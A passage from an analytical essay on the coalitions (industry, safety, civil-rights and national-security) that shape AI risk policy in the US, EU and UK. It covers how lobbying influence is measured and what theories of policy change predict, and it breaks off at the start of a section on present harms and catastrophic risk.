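# Which coalitions drive shifts in AI risk policy, and why

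## What counts as a shift in AI risk policy, and how can its cause be shown?

AI risk policy is the set of laws, orders and government practices that aim to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. Before 2021, many governments had published principles for AI, but few had written rules. Since then, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all adopted AI risk policies and later turned away from parts of them, and in June 2026 the United States turned partly back. Companies, campaigners, researchers and security officials pushed for these shifts or fought them, usually in loose alliances that political scientists call advocacy coalitions. It is fairly easy to find out which coalition welcomed a shift, but harder to find out which one caused it.

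AI risk policy has four main parts. Rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, apply to the few companies that build them. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Rules on particular uses cover sensitive uses of AI, whoever built the model. The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, and puts duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications. Government testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models, generally by agreement with the developers. Export controls limit who abroad may buy the advanced chips that developers need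 for training.

Governments pursue several aims through AI policy. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, lists harm prevention, fundamental rights, innovation, industrial policy, the wider social effects of AI, and national security. It finds all of these aims in every jurisdiction it covers. Their priority differs between jurisdictions and changes over time. A government can therefore change its policy by reranking its aims, without giving up any of them.

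### The instruments

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it stands until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies, which the next president can revoke on taking office. Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, though lawyers dispute whether an order alone can do that. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. An EU regulation is a law that binds people and companies in every member state without needing national legislation. A code of practice describes how companies can meet a legal duty, and signing it is optional. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise to do something the law doesn't require.

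The softer instruments can closely resemble law. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026, gives the example of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the code as comparable to official technical standards, but only the standards give companies that follow them a legal presumption of compliance.

### Four features of a shift

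A shift in AI risk policy is a change in at least one of four features: the policy's direction (towards more or less government control), how binding it is, what it targets (models or uses), and who enforces it. Headlines usually report only the direction, which makes some policies look more alike than they are.

Two American orders show the difference. In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which sets up a framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving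 the safety review he abolished* (2026) found that the new arrangement "closely mirrors" the old one. The two are similar in direction and target, but the 2026 framework is voluntary, and its text states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The enforcer also changed. Under Biden, developers reported to the Commerce Department. Now the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

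A single law can also loosen some rules and add others, so classifying the whole law as deregulation can miss new restrictions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed the rules on high-risk systems and softened a duty on companies to train their staff in AI, but it also added a ban on tools that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

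### Speech, text and enforcement

Official speech, legal text and enforcement can each change without the other two. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and in June the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing body. Yet according to the German Marshall Fund, the administration's own memos to federal agencies kept human oversight and risk management for "high-impact AI", in wording close to that of Biden-era policies. Conversely, the June 2026 order creates a new form of government review, even though it opens by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

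European officials said the 2026 amendments to the AI Act would simplify the law and reduce burdens. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. That seems right about the high-risk rules, whose dates changed much more than their content. It seems too sweeping about the regulation as a whole, given the new ban.

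Reports often overstate what a president has achieved by acting alone. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported an order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws and singled out California, which had enacted more of them since 2016 than any other state. Other outlets announced that Trump had blocked such laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised them because an executive order cannot do that. The order could, however, set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. Nearly a year later, it was still unsettled whether the federal government could override these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a privacy organisation that has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that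 December.

A shift in enforcement is the easiest of the three to miss, since it may not change the text of any law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the US Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The federal government's stance towards that law changed without any change to its wording. In the EU, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the power to fine their providers took effect only a year later.

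On these criteria, the main reversals up to early December 2026 are the following.

| Date | Where | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EU | The Commission moves from ethical guidelines to a proposal for binding AI rules |
| October 2023 | US | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests |
| November 2023 | UK | A government committed to light-touch regulation launches an AI Safety Institute |
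| January 2025 | US | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| February 2025 | UK | The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| May 2025 | US | The Commerce Department drops a Biden-era rule on worldwide exports of AI chips |
| June 2025 | US | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| September 2025 | California | The governor signs SB 53, a year after vetoing a stricter bill |
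| December 2025 | US | President Trump orders federal action against state AI laws |
| June 2026 | US | President Trump creates a voluntary government review of frontier models |
| July 2026 | EU | The EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### Getting one's way and causing it

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Influence in this sense is causal and can't be observed directly. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, note that researchers have to infer it, for instance by asking what would have happened if the actor had done nothing. Researchers can observe preference attainment, which is how closely the adopted policy matches what a group asked for.

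In a hypothetical case, a government is deciding how closely to check AI models before release, on a scale from 0 (no check) to 100 (a compulsory licence). Current policy is at 10. An industry association asks for 20, a safety group asks for 80, and the government settles on 40. By simple distance, the association did better, because the outcome is 20 points from its demand and 40 from the safety group's.

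Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, argue that simple distance misleads because it ignores where policy would have stayed without a decision. Their score compares the two gaps:

success = |demand − status quo| − |demand − outcome|

For the association this gives 10 − 20 = −10, and for the safety group 70 − 40 = +30. The association is closer to the outcome but has lost ground, because policy was 10 points from its position and is now 20 points away. Dür and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They had European Commission officials place the positions of 1,043 lobbying actors on 112 disputed issues from 2008 to 2010. The typical business position was closer to the outcome than the typical citizen group's, yet business scored −1.8 on average and citizen groups 25.2.

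But a score of +30 does not show that the safety group achieved anything. Suppose the ministry in charge had wanted 60 from the start, the association talked it down to 40, and no official ever read the safety group's letter. The safety group would still score +30 despite having no influence, while the association would score −10 even though it moved the policy by 20 points. A group that loses may still have averted something worse, which Dür lists among the main obstacles to measuring influence. A group can also win by what political scientists call luck, because officials, voters or a more powerful ally already wanted the same thing. It may not even have to try. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little.

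The measured size of a shift also depends on the starting point. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft of Trump's June 2026 order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30. Compared with the draft, those officials got 60 of the 76 days they wanted cut. Compared with having no order, they gained nothing and face a review period of up to 30 days. The draft is the right baseline for asking who shaped the final bargaining, and having no order is the right one for asking who gained from the policy. Neither comparison shows whether the officials really wanted 14 days or were making an opening bid.

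Researchers can also ask groups how influential they think they are, or ask other people in the field, but the answers do not agree with this measure. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, used all three measures on 312 organisations active in Swiss energy policy. Those with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential and had a stronger reputation for influence, but they attained less of what they had asked for. Money may improve an organisation's reputation more readily than its results, or rich organisations may ask for more and pursue goals that are harder to achieve. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

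### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case. The researcher works out what evidence each step of the claim should have left and then looks for it.

If the safety group in the invented case moved the ministry, its proposal must have reached the officials before they settled on 40. A ministry draft that predates the group's letter and already contains the figure would refute the claim. If the letter came first, the claim is still only possible, because many other letters came first too. Political scientists call this a hoop test, which can rule a claim out but can't prove it. A smoking-gun test works the other way. If the final text repeats an odd phrase, or better still a mistake, found only in the group's letter, the claim is close to proved. The absence of such a phrase shows little, since the group may have made its case by phone. For either test, the researcher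 needs rival explanations to compare with the claim, and theories of policy change are one source of them.

Hoop tests depend heavily on dates, and the official date of a decision can be the wrong one to use. The EU published its delay to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, after the Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council, which represents the national governments, agreed on 29 June. But the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a letter of 13 May in which the Council's side promised to approve the Parliament's position, on the basis of a provisional agreement. A lobbying campaign or an AI accident in June would therefore have come too late to shape the terms.

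Dür judges that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. A researcher who demands evidence for every link in a process will find gaps wherever people lobbied in private, and may mistake the lack of evidence for evidence that there was no influence. Preference attainment, which compares demands with outcomes, captures the effects of private lobbying but also credits groups that got what they wanted by luck. The obvious remedy is to use both methods, although Dür admits that this doesn't settle what to do when they disagree.

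### Lobbyists and anonymous officials

Much of the evidence about closed-door decisions comes from people who took part, and they have reasons to slant it. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress the members who pay them, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents into organising. Officials like to present their decisions as their own. Dür found that campaign groups and business lobbyists in European trade policy complained of each other's power. People also misremember, since they fit what they recall into a tidy story. When a source is anonymous, readers cannot tell which motives to allow for.

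Quantitative studies have the same problem. Dür and colleagues took their data from Commission officials, who had a stake in how their own proposals were portrayed. The researchers checked 251 positions against written submissions and found close agreement, which supports the data on what groups asked for. They did not check where the officials had placed the status quo or the outcome, and the score depends on both.

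Trump's decision to postpone a broader AI order he had planned to sign on 21 May 2026 shows how much an insider account can establish about cause. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the decision "reportedly followed" calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, gives the president's own reason, a worry that such a policy could dull America's technological edge. The two accounts are compatible, because the callers may have given him that worry or repeated what he already thought. If the calls came before the postponement, the claim that they caused it passes a hoop test. To show much more than that, a researcher would need something like a dated note of the callers' objections to compare with the clauses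 dropped between the May draft and the June order.

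## What do theories of policy change predict?

Political scientists have proposed several general theories of policy change, most of them since the 1980s. They disagree about what matters most when a policy changes: which coalition holds office, whether someone has a proposal ready, how people picture the issue, how closely the public is watching, or who has the most money. The history of AI policy can therefore provide evidence against some of these theories and not others.

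### Beliefs and power

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the advocacy coalition framework, which explains policy by the beliefs of the people who compete to shape it. Sabatier's *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988) examines policy change over periods of a decade or more. The framework's basic unit is the policy subsystem, the actors and institutions that regularly deal with one policy issue. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) includes in the subsystem anyone who tries to influence the issue, from officials and companies to scientists and journalists. Within a subsystem, people who share beliefs work together to turn them into policy before their opponents can do the same. Researchers usually find one to five coalitions, and sometimes one dominates for a long time.

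Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith divided beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person brings to every issue, such as how much freedom to give up for safety. Policy core beliefs are basic positions on one issue, such as how dangerous frontier models are and whether the government should act. Secondary beliefs are about details, such as the size of a fine. People give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core. A safety group might therefore accept 30 days of government testing instead of 90, but it would be unlikely to decide that no testing was needed.

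People also use their beliefs to filter what they learn, and they remember defeats better than victories. As a result, they exaggerate their opponents' power and malice, which Sabatier and colleagues called the "devil shift." This helps hold coalitions together, since a frightening enemy makes it seem risky to do nothing. The devil shift may also explain why Dür found European campaigners and business lobbyists each complaining about the other side's power.

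In this framework, policies are the translated beliefs of whoever won, so they too have a core and secondary parts. A major change is a change to the core. There are four routes to one:

- A shock from outside the subsystem, such as an election fought on other issues.
- A shock from inside it, such as an accident that the policy was meant to prevent. People assign blame more readily after an inside shock.
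- Learning, when experience or evidence changes what coalition members believe. Members of opposing coalitions are most likely to learn from each other when conflict between them is moderate, when they meet in a respected professional forum, and when they have accepted data to argue about.
- A negotiated agreement between opponents. The most important condition is a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the present policy unacceptable and neither has another institution to turn to.

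None of the four routes is enough by itself to change policy, because a coalition still has to exploit the opportunity. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that how coalitions do this is "largely unknown". They suggest looking at how each route redistributes resources such as legal authority, public opinion, information, money, skilful leaders and supporters ready to act.

The framework's boldest hypothesis is that the core of a government programme will not change significantly while the coalition that created it remains in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. For example, if the core of California's AI laws changed significantly while the coalition that created them was still in power, that would contradict the hypothesis unless Congress had imposed the change.

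### Problems, proposals and timing

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) sets out the multiple streams framework. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the framework is meant to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve the government's attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop and revise proposals, often with no particular problem in view. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the balance of power between parties.

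Major change becomes possible in a policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political situation coincide. Someone must then connect these three. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, who invests time, reputation or money to attach a preferred proposal to a problem when a window opens. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. Researchers have also studied technology companies as policy entrepreneurs.

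Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out a solution, so the solution may have to exist already. This reverses the usual account, in which a government notices a problem and then designs a response. If Kingdon is right, the measure adopted will often predate the event its supporters cite, and may fit that event badly. For example, a bill written with biological weapons in mind could pass because of a cyberattack.

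The two frameworks also differ on how quickly policy can change. In multiple streams, a government can change course within months, without any coalition losing office, if its leaders become receptive to a proposal that is ready. The coalition framework predicts that leaders who helped create a programme will defend its core even when a policy window opens.

### Images and venues

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining why policy changes than why it stays the same for long periods. Brookings treats this as one of the theory's limitations and uses the idea of policy monopolies to help explain stability. That idea comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) introduced punctuated equilibrium, a theory of long stability broken by sudden change.

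A policy monopoly depends on a policy image, which is the common way an issue is understood, and on control of a venue, which is an institution with the authority to decide. If people see an issue as technical, few outsiders get involved and a specialised committee or agency can handle it alone. That institution then hears mainly from those who share its view, so the image goes unchallenged. According to *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005), policymakers once treated pesticides as a question of how to grow more food and considered information about environmental damage irrelevant.

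A policy monopoly can break down when opponents promote a different image of the issue and another institution takes an interest. Members of that institution bring in new participants, who spread the new image and attract still more institutions. Policy can then change sharply, partly because the old arrangement had kept out years of unwelcome information. Attention alone may not be enough, because if the old institution keeps control, it can wait until the public loses interest.

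Opponents can speed up this process by venue shopping, which means taking an issue to the institution most likely to decide it in their favour. Institutions have different members, rules and duties, so they can reach different decisions on the same facts. An economics ministry may ask what a rule on AI testing would cost companies, while a defence committee may ask what a hostile state could do with an untested model. A coalition that loses in a national legislature can try a court, a regulator, a state government or a supranational body such as the EU. Both sides can do this, and the winners in one venue have good reason to keep the issue out of the others. A related tactic, subsystem shopping, attaches the issue to a different policy area.

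Under the coalition framework, venue shopping gives coalitions less reason to compromise, because a coalition that can still try a friendlier institution is not in a hurting stalemate. Opponents should therefore find it harder to settle in a political system with many venues, such as the American one.

### The statistical test

Jones and Baumgartner attribute sudden policy changes to the way governments handle information. Officials cannot attend to everything, so they ignore some signals and give others too much weight. If they responded proportionately to many separate pieces of news, the sizes of policy changes would roughly follow a bell curve, with mostly small and moderate changes and very few extreme ones. Disproportionate attention produces more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would.

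Statisticians measure this pattern with kurtosis, which depends heavily on extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (change − mean)²]²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The table compares the percentage changes in two invented government programmes' budgets over ten years, with the changes sorted by size. Both programmes have an average change of zero.

| Programme | Yearly changes (%) | Average square | Average fourth power | Kurtosis |
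|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | −7, −6, −3, −3, −1, 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 | 20.8 | 772 | 1.8 |
| Punctuated | −10, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10 | 20.8 | 2,000.8 | 4.6 |

Both programmes have the same variance, the average square, which is the usual measure of spread. Their kurtosis differs because it uses fourth powers, which give large values far more weight. The two years of 10% changes account for almost all of the punctuated programme's kurtosis. Without those years, its kurtosis would be 1.0, lower than the gradual programme's.

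The test needs a long record because of this sensitivity. Jones and Baumgartner spent more than fifteen years assembling data on US government activities across the full range of policy topics. AI risk policy has about five years of frequent decisions, and it has no natural unit, like a dollar, for comparing an export rule with a ban on social scoring. The eleven reversals listed in the previous section cannot substitute for such data because they were selected for being large, so they don't show how common small changes are. Researchers can therefore test the proposed mechanism for AI, in which image and venue change together, but they cannot yet test for the statistical pattern that mechanism should produce.

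### Events and the groups that use them

All three theories allow for disasters and scandals to contribute to policy change, and Thomas Birkland has studied these in more detail. A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful (or potentially harmful) event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original concept of focusing events was too broad, and that later researchers have mostly kept only its sudden, unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda.

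In Birkland's account, an event affects policy by giving advocates more persuasive arguments for changes they favour, so it should matter most where groups have already organised and know what they want. A near miss may therefore lead to a law if a well-prepared group takes it up, while an accident that injures people whom no organisation represents may lead only to a week of news coverage.

The timing in the definition matters for AI because developers and security agencies often learn of a dangerous ability before anyone else. A secret test result can alarm ministers, but it is not a focusing event until the public hears of it. Officials who act on the secret result are responding to something other than a focusing event, perhaps expert advice.

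### Attention and money

Pepper Culpepper's theory of quiet politics is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (*Business Power and Democratic Politics*, 2012). Salience is how much the public cares about an issue. His evidence comes mainly from rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which few voters follow, and he contrasts these with the more widely followed fights over executive pay.

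In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper argues that managers succeed on quiet issues because of their superior lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, rather than campaign donations. Governments often refer complicated matters to expert committees, and companies supply many of the experts. Politicians risk little by accepting the result as long as they think voters are not watching. Media coverage makes deferring to business riskier for them.

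Culpepper's later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), reviews research that complicates the rule. In Switzerland, a united business community lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay, as the theory predicts for issues that attract attention. But it won a vote on inheritance tax by arguing that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Business can therefore win even when an issue attracts attention, if its story persuades people. Business can also split, as it did in Britain after the financial crisis. Once the government had decided on harsh reforms, the large banks stopped defending their common interests and each tried to protect itself. Quiet politics doesn't help only business, since powerful Danish unions use it too.

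Regulatory capture is the rival account, in which resources determine policy. A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it is supposed to control. In the strongest version, which Culpepper attributes to Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, the rich turn economic power into political power, which makes them richer. On this view, public attention may embarrass the winners but does not stop them. Capture can also lead to more rules, since a large company may welcome an expensive licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford. To test for capture, researchers therefore have to look at who bears the cost of a rule as well as how strict it is.

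Jones and Baumgartner describe as "vastly overstated" the idea that interests win because they have resources. Oeri and colleagues' results on Swiss energy are also some evidence against capture. Neither rules out capture in AI policy, where a few very large companies have most of the technical knowledge a regulator would need.

### One invented case

Suppose a country relies on companies to test frontier models voluntarily. The economics ministry set up this programme at the urging of the industry coalition, whose allies still run the government. A developer then discovers that its newest model can break into hospital computer systems without human help. It has not released the model, and nobody has been harmed. A safety group has had a licensing bill ready for a year. The national security agency wants to examine models before release. Most companies oppose any legal duty, but the largest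 developer could accept a licence.

If the developer tells only the ministry, most of the theories make similar predictions. There is no focusing event, because the public does not know. The ministry keeps control and still sees AI as an economic matter, so punctuated equilibrium predicts little change. Quiet politics and capture both predict a response that suits the industry, such as a revised voluntary code. Such a response would support all of these theories about equally.

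If a newspaper publishes the discovery, the theories' predictions diverge. Capture theory still predicts an outcome the richest companies can accept, perhaps the licence the largest developer would tolerate. Quiet politics predicts that the industry coalition will lose ground while coverage lasts and recover some of it later, when officials write the technical rules. In Birkland's account, the result depends on the safety group, because the story should fade if no organised group uses it. Multiple streams adds that the group needs its bill ready and ministers willing to listen. It also predicts that any law will closely resemble last year's text, even if that text hardly mentions hospitals.

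Punctuated equilibrium puts more weight on the security agency. If people start to see frontier models as weapons and the agency takes over from the ministry, policy could change dramatically. If the ministry stays in charge, even heavy coverage should produce only a modest adjustment.

The coalition framework makes the most restrictive prediction. The discovery is a shock inside the subsystem, and critics will blame the people who designed the voluntary programme. But the framework predicts that as long as those people hold power, they will concede only details, such as a longer testing period, and keep testing voluntary. If the same government made testing compulsory six weeks later, this would contradict the framework, but it could fit the other theories under the right conditions. If the government instead lost an election and its successor made testing compulsory, this would fit the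 framework, but also almost any theory in which elections matter.

### Making the theories easier to refute

Multiple streams is hard to refute because its terms are flexible. A researcher can say that a law passed because an entrepreneur used an open window, or that it didn't pass because the window closed or the entrepreneur failed. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, regards this flexibility as both the theory's appeal and its weakness, and finds that most scholars apply the theory superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results.

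Researchers can make the policy-window theory easier to test by identifying the window without looking at the outcome. They could define it as the six months after a widely reported incident or a change of government, and list the proposals that already existed when it opened. The theory still would not predict which window will produce a law, but it would clearly fail if officials invented a major measure after the window opened.

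The coalition framework has a similar problem. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally held that major change required an outside shock. Weible and Nohrstedt revised the hypothesis to cover all four routes "or some combination thereof", and it is hard to imagine a major change that none of them preceded. *Policy Change* (2017), a review of 148 policy processes in 67 articles, found that researchers often cited more than one route and needed to be clearer about how they applied the framework. Dowding argues in *The advocacy coalition framework* that most of the framework's hypotheses are relatively trivial and that few have much evidence behind them.

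That criticism seems right about the four routes but too harsh on the hypothesis about power, which rules out a specific outcome. But the hypothesis is useful only if researchers define "in power" beforehand. Otherwise, whenever a government reverses itself, a defender of the framework can say that a different coalition must have taken over behind the scenes. Weible and Nohrstedt describe formal legal authority as the main resource of a dominant coalition, so a sensible rule is to count a coalition as in power while its members or allies hold the offices that make the decision. Researchers must also identify the core of a programme in advance, because otherwise they can label whichever parts survived as the core.

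Another objection is that the framework suits mature subsystems, whose participants have known each other for years. AI policy is young, and its coalitions may still be forming. A company that changes sides may have abandoned a belief or may never have had a settled one. Researchers have begun to adapt the framework to early-stage subsystems, as in Ingold's (2025) chapter, *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025).

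Five years of AI policy cannot confirm that alliances last for a decade, but if important members switched sides, that would be evidence against it. A few defections would not settle the question, since studies of older policy areas have found both stable alliances and defections.

Shared beliefs also don't explain companies' positions as well, since a company may support a rule because it hurts a competitor. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Pechmann and Hinkel, 2026) adds "material beliefs" to the framework to cover self-interested actors. The original framework already predicts that leaders of groups that exist for a cause are more constrained in the positions they take than leaders of groups that exist for material gain. AI companies should therefore change their positions more easily than campaign groups.

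### Predictions that could fail

The table lists the main predictions in a form that the history of AI policy could contradict. Most describe tendencies, so a single exception would weaken but not refute them. The first is stricter because the framework allows only one exception to it.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advocacy coalitions | The core of a programme survives while the coalition that created it holds power, unless a higher jurisdiction overrides it | The same coalition reverses its own core policy without an order from above |
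| Advocacy coalitions | Allies and opponents in major disputes stay much the same for about a decade | Leading members switch sides within a few years on whether government should act |
| Advocacy coalitions | Companies change their positions more easily than campaign groups do | Campaign groups change position as often as companies |
| Advocacy coalitions | Opponents rarely compromise while one of them has a better venue to try | Opponents settle although one could expect to win elsewhere |
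| Multiple streams | A measure adopted in a policy window existed as a proposal before the window opened | Officials devise the measure from scratch after the window opens |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Large changes come when the policy image and the venue change together | A large change occurs under the old image in the old venue, or both change and policy does not |
| Focusing events | Among similar incidents, those that organised groups are ready to use change policy most | Policy changes just as much after incidents that no organised group takes up |
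| Quiet politics | The industry coalition gets more of what it wants on issues that attract little attention | It does equally well on issues that attract a lot |
| Regulatory capture | The richest companies get acceptable rules however much attention an issue attracts | Governments repeatedly impose costly rules on those companies against their wishes |

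## Who are the coalitions, and what holds each together?

Four loose groups compete over AI risk policy. The safety coalition worries most about catastrophe and loss of control, while the civil-rights coalition worries most about discrimination, surveillance and harm to consumers and workers. The national-security coalition is most concerned about hostile states, and the industry coalition about the rules themselves. A group is an advocacy coalition in the strict sense only if its members share policy core beliefs and coordinate over time, so companies that oppose the same bill for different reasons do not qualify, even if they defeat it.

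### Beliefs, allies and resources

The fullest record of American positions dates from early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received 10,068. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the comments closely and used a language model to classify all 10,068.

In those comments, the industry coalition mainly argued that the United States leads the world in AI and would lose that lead under heavy or inconsistent rules. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms asked for federal preemption of state laws. Trade bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce wanted voluntary standards instead of mandates. The coalition's allies in government have included David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. Apart from money, its main resource is technical knowledge, because an agency that can't check a claim about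 a model has to rely on someone else's word. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of public comments on AI rules (2026), describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

The civil-rights coalition bases its arguments on harm that has already happened. In its comment, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights cited denied loans, wrongful arrests and worse health care, and asked for legally enforceable bias audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted agencies to consult the public before buying AI tools. It sees state legislatures as allies and praised them for taking up questions of fairness. The coalition's best resource is its record of documented cases, but Carvão and colleagues note that it is short of funds.

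The safety coalition believes that frontier models could cause a catastrophe and that governments should not leave this risk to the companies that build them. It includes the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation. It favours compulsory testing before release, independent audits and sometimes licences. Its allies in government include Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, and a less likely one, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who has told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on harms from AI companions. Famous scientists, such as the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and people inside the laboratories also support the coalition. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for government help in creating ways to slow AI development deliberately.

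The national-security coalition sees AI as a strategic asset and wants to stop rivals, especially China, from stealing it or pulling ahead. It needs allies inside government less because many of its members are government officials. They control export licences, choose the models for the new federal review and hold classified information that outsiders cannot contest. Outside government, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike and suppliers of classified computing, such as Microsoft and Amazon, share much of this outlook. The coalition favours export controls, classified testing and military purchasing.

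### Two coalitions, four or six

Researchers disagree about how many coalitions there are. Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) applied the advocacy coalition framework to US policy under President Biden and found two. The "innovation regulationists" wanted minimal regulation, while the "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The researchers coded each coalition's beliefs, resources and strategies, and concluded that the innovation regulationists had steered policy towards limited regulation.

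This is weak evidence, because the study is known only from a conference abstract, which gives neither the number of documents coded nor any test of coordination. The first group may also have been lucky rather than influential, a problem Dür described, since Congress might have passed little whatever the group did. The conclusion about influence is also hard to reconcile with the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order.

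Carvão and colleagues used six worldview categories instead of two: accelerationists, responsible AI advocates, open AI innovators, safety advocates, supporters of public interest AI, and national security hawks. The model could give each comment a primary and a secondary worldview. After discarding 485 comments as vague or off-topic, they had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society".

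They found that positions varied widely within the private sector. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mostly wanted speed. Microsoft and IBM gave more weight to trust and documentation, although IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation, and one of them, True Ventures, called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Anthropic was the main exception in favor of regulation. It wanted compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities if there was evidence of a critical national security risk.

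The study is strong on what the best-known companies said, because the researchers read those submissions themselves and quote them at length. The classification of the other comments is less reliable. Two language models agreed on the type of institution about 99% of the time but on the worldview only about 85% of the time, and they could both be wrong even when they agreed. The civil-society category also mixes private individuals and campaigners with trade associations and PepsiCo. The commenters chose to write to the White House, so they are not a random sample, though the researchers call the comments a "representative snapshot" of American opinion.

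The researchers told the model to label arguments about American leadership in a global race as national security hawkishness. Companies that oppose regulation use that argument constantly, and a company can talk about China without having any ties to defence officials. Some of the apparent overlap between industry and the security hawks may therefore come from this coding rule.

The number of coalitions depends partly on what researchers ask. If they ask only whether the government should regulate more, two groups are enough. If they also ask what the danger is, as the framework's definition of policy core beliefs implies they should, the side that wants regulation splits into people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe. Four groups is also within the usual range for a subsystem.

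Neither study measures coordination, which the definition also requires. Many companies complained about a "patchwork" of state laws, but they could have done so independently, since each would bear the cost of complying. Trade associations are better evidence, because companies join them to act together. By that standard, industry is a coalition on preemption but not on many other issues. The civil-rights groups clearly share beliefs, but their separate comments don't show that they coordinated.

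The national-security group is the hardest to judge. Officials in one government coordinate because their jobs require it, so their cooperation is weak evidence of shared beliefs. Their corporate allies disagree about open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta argued in 2025 that spreading these models abroad would strengthen American influence. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some of them and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime".

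### Present harms and catastrophic risk

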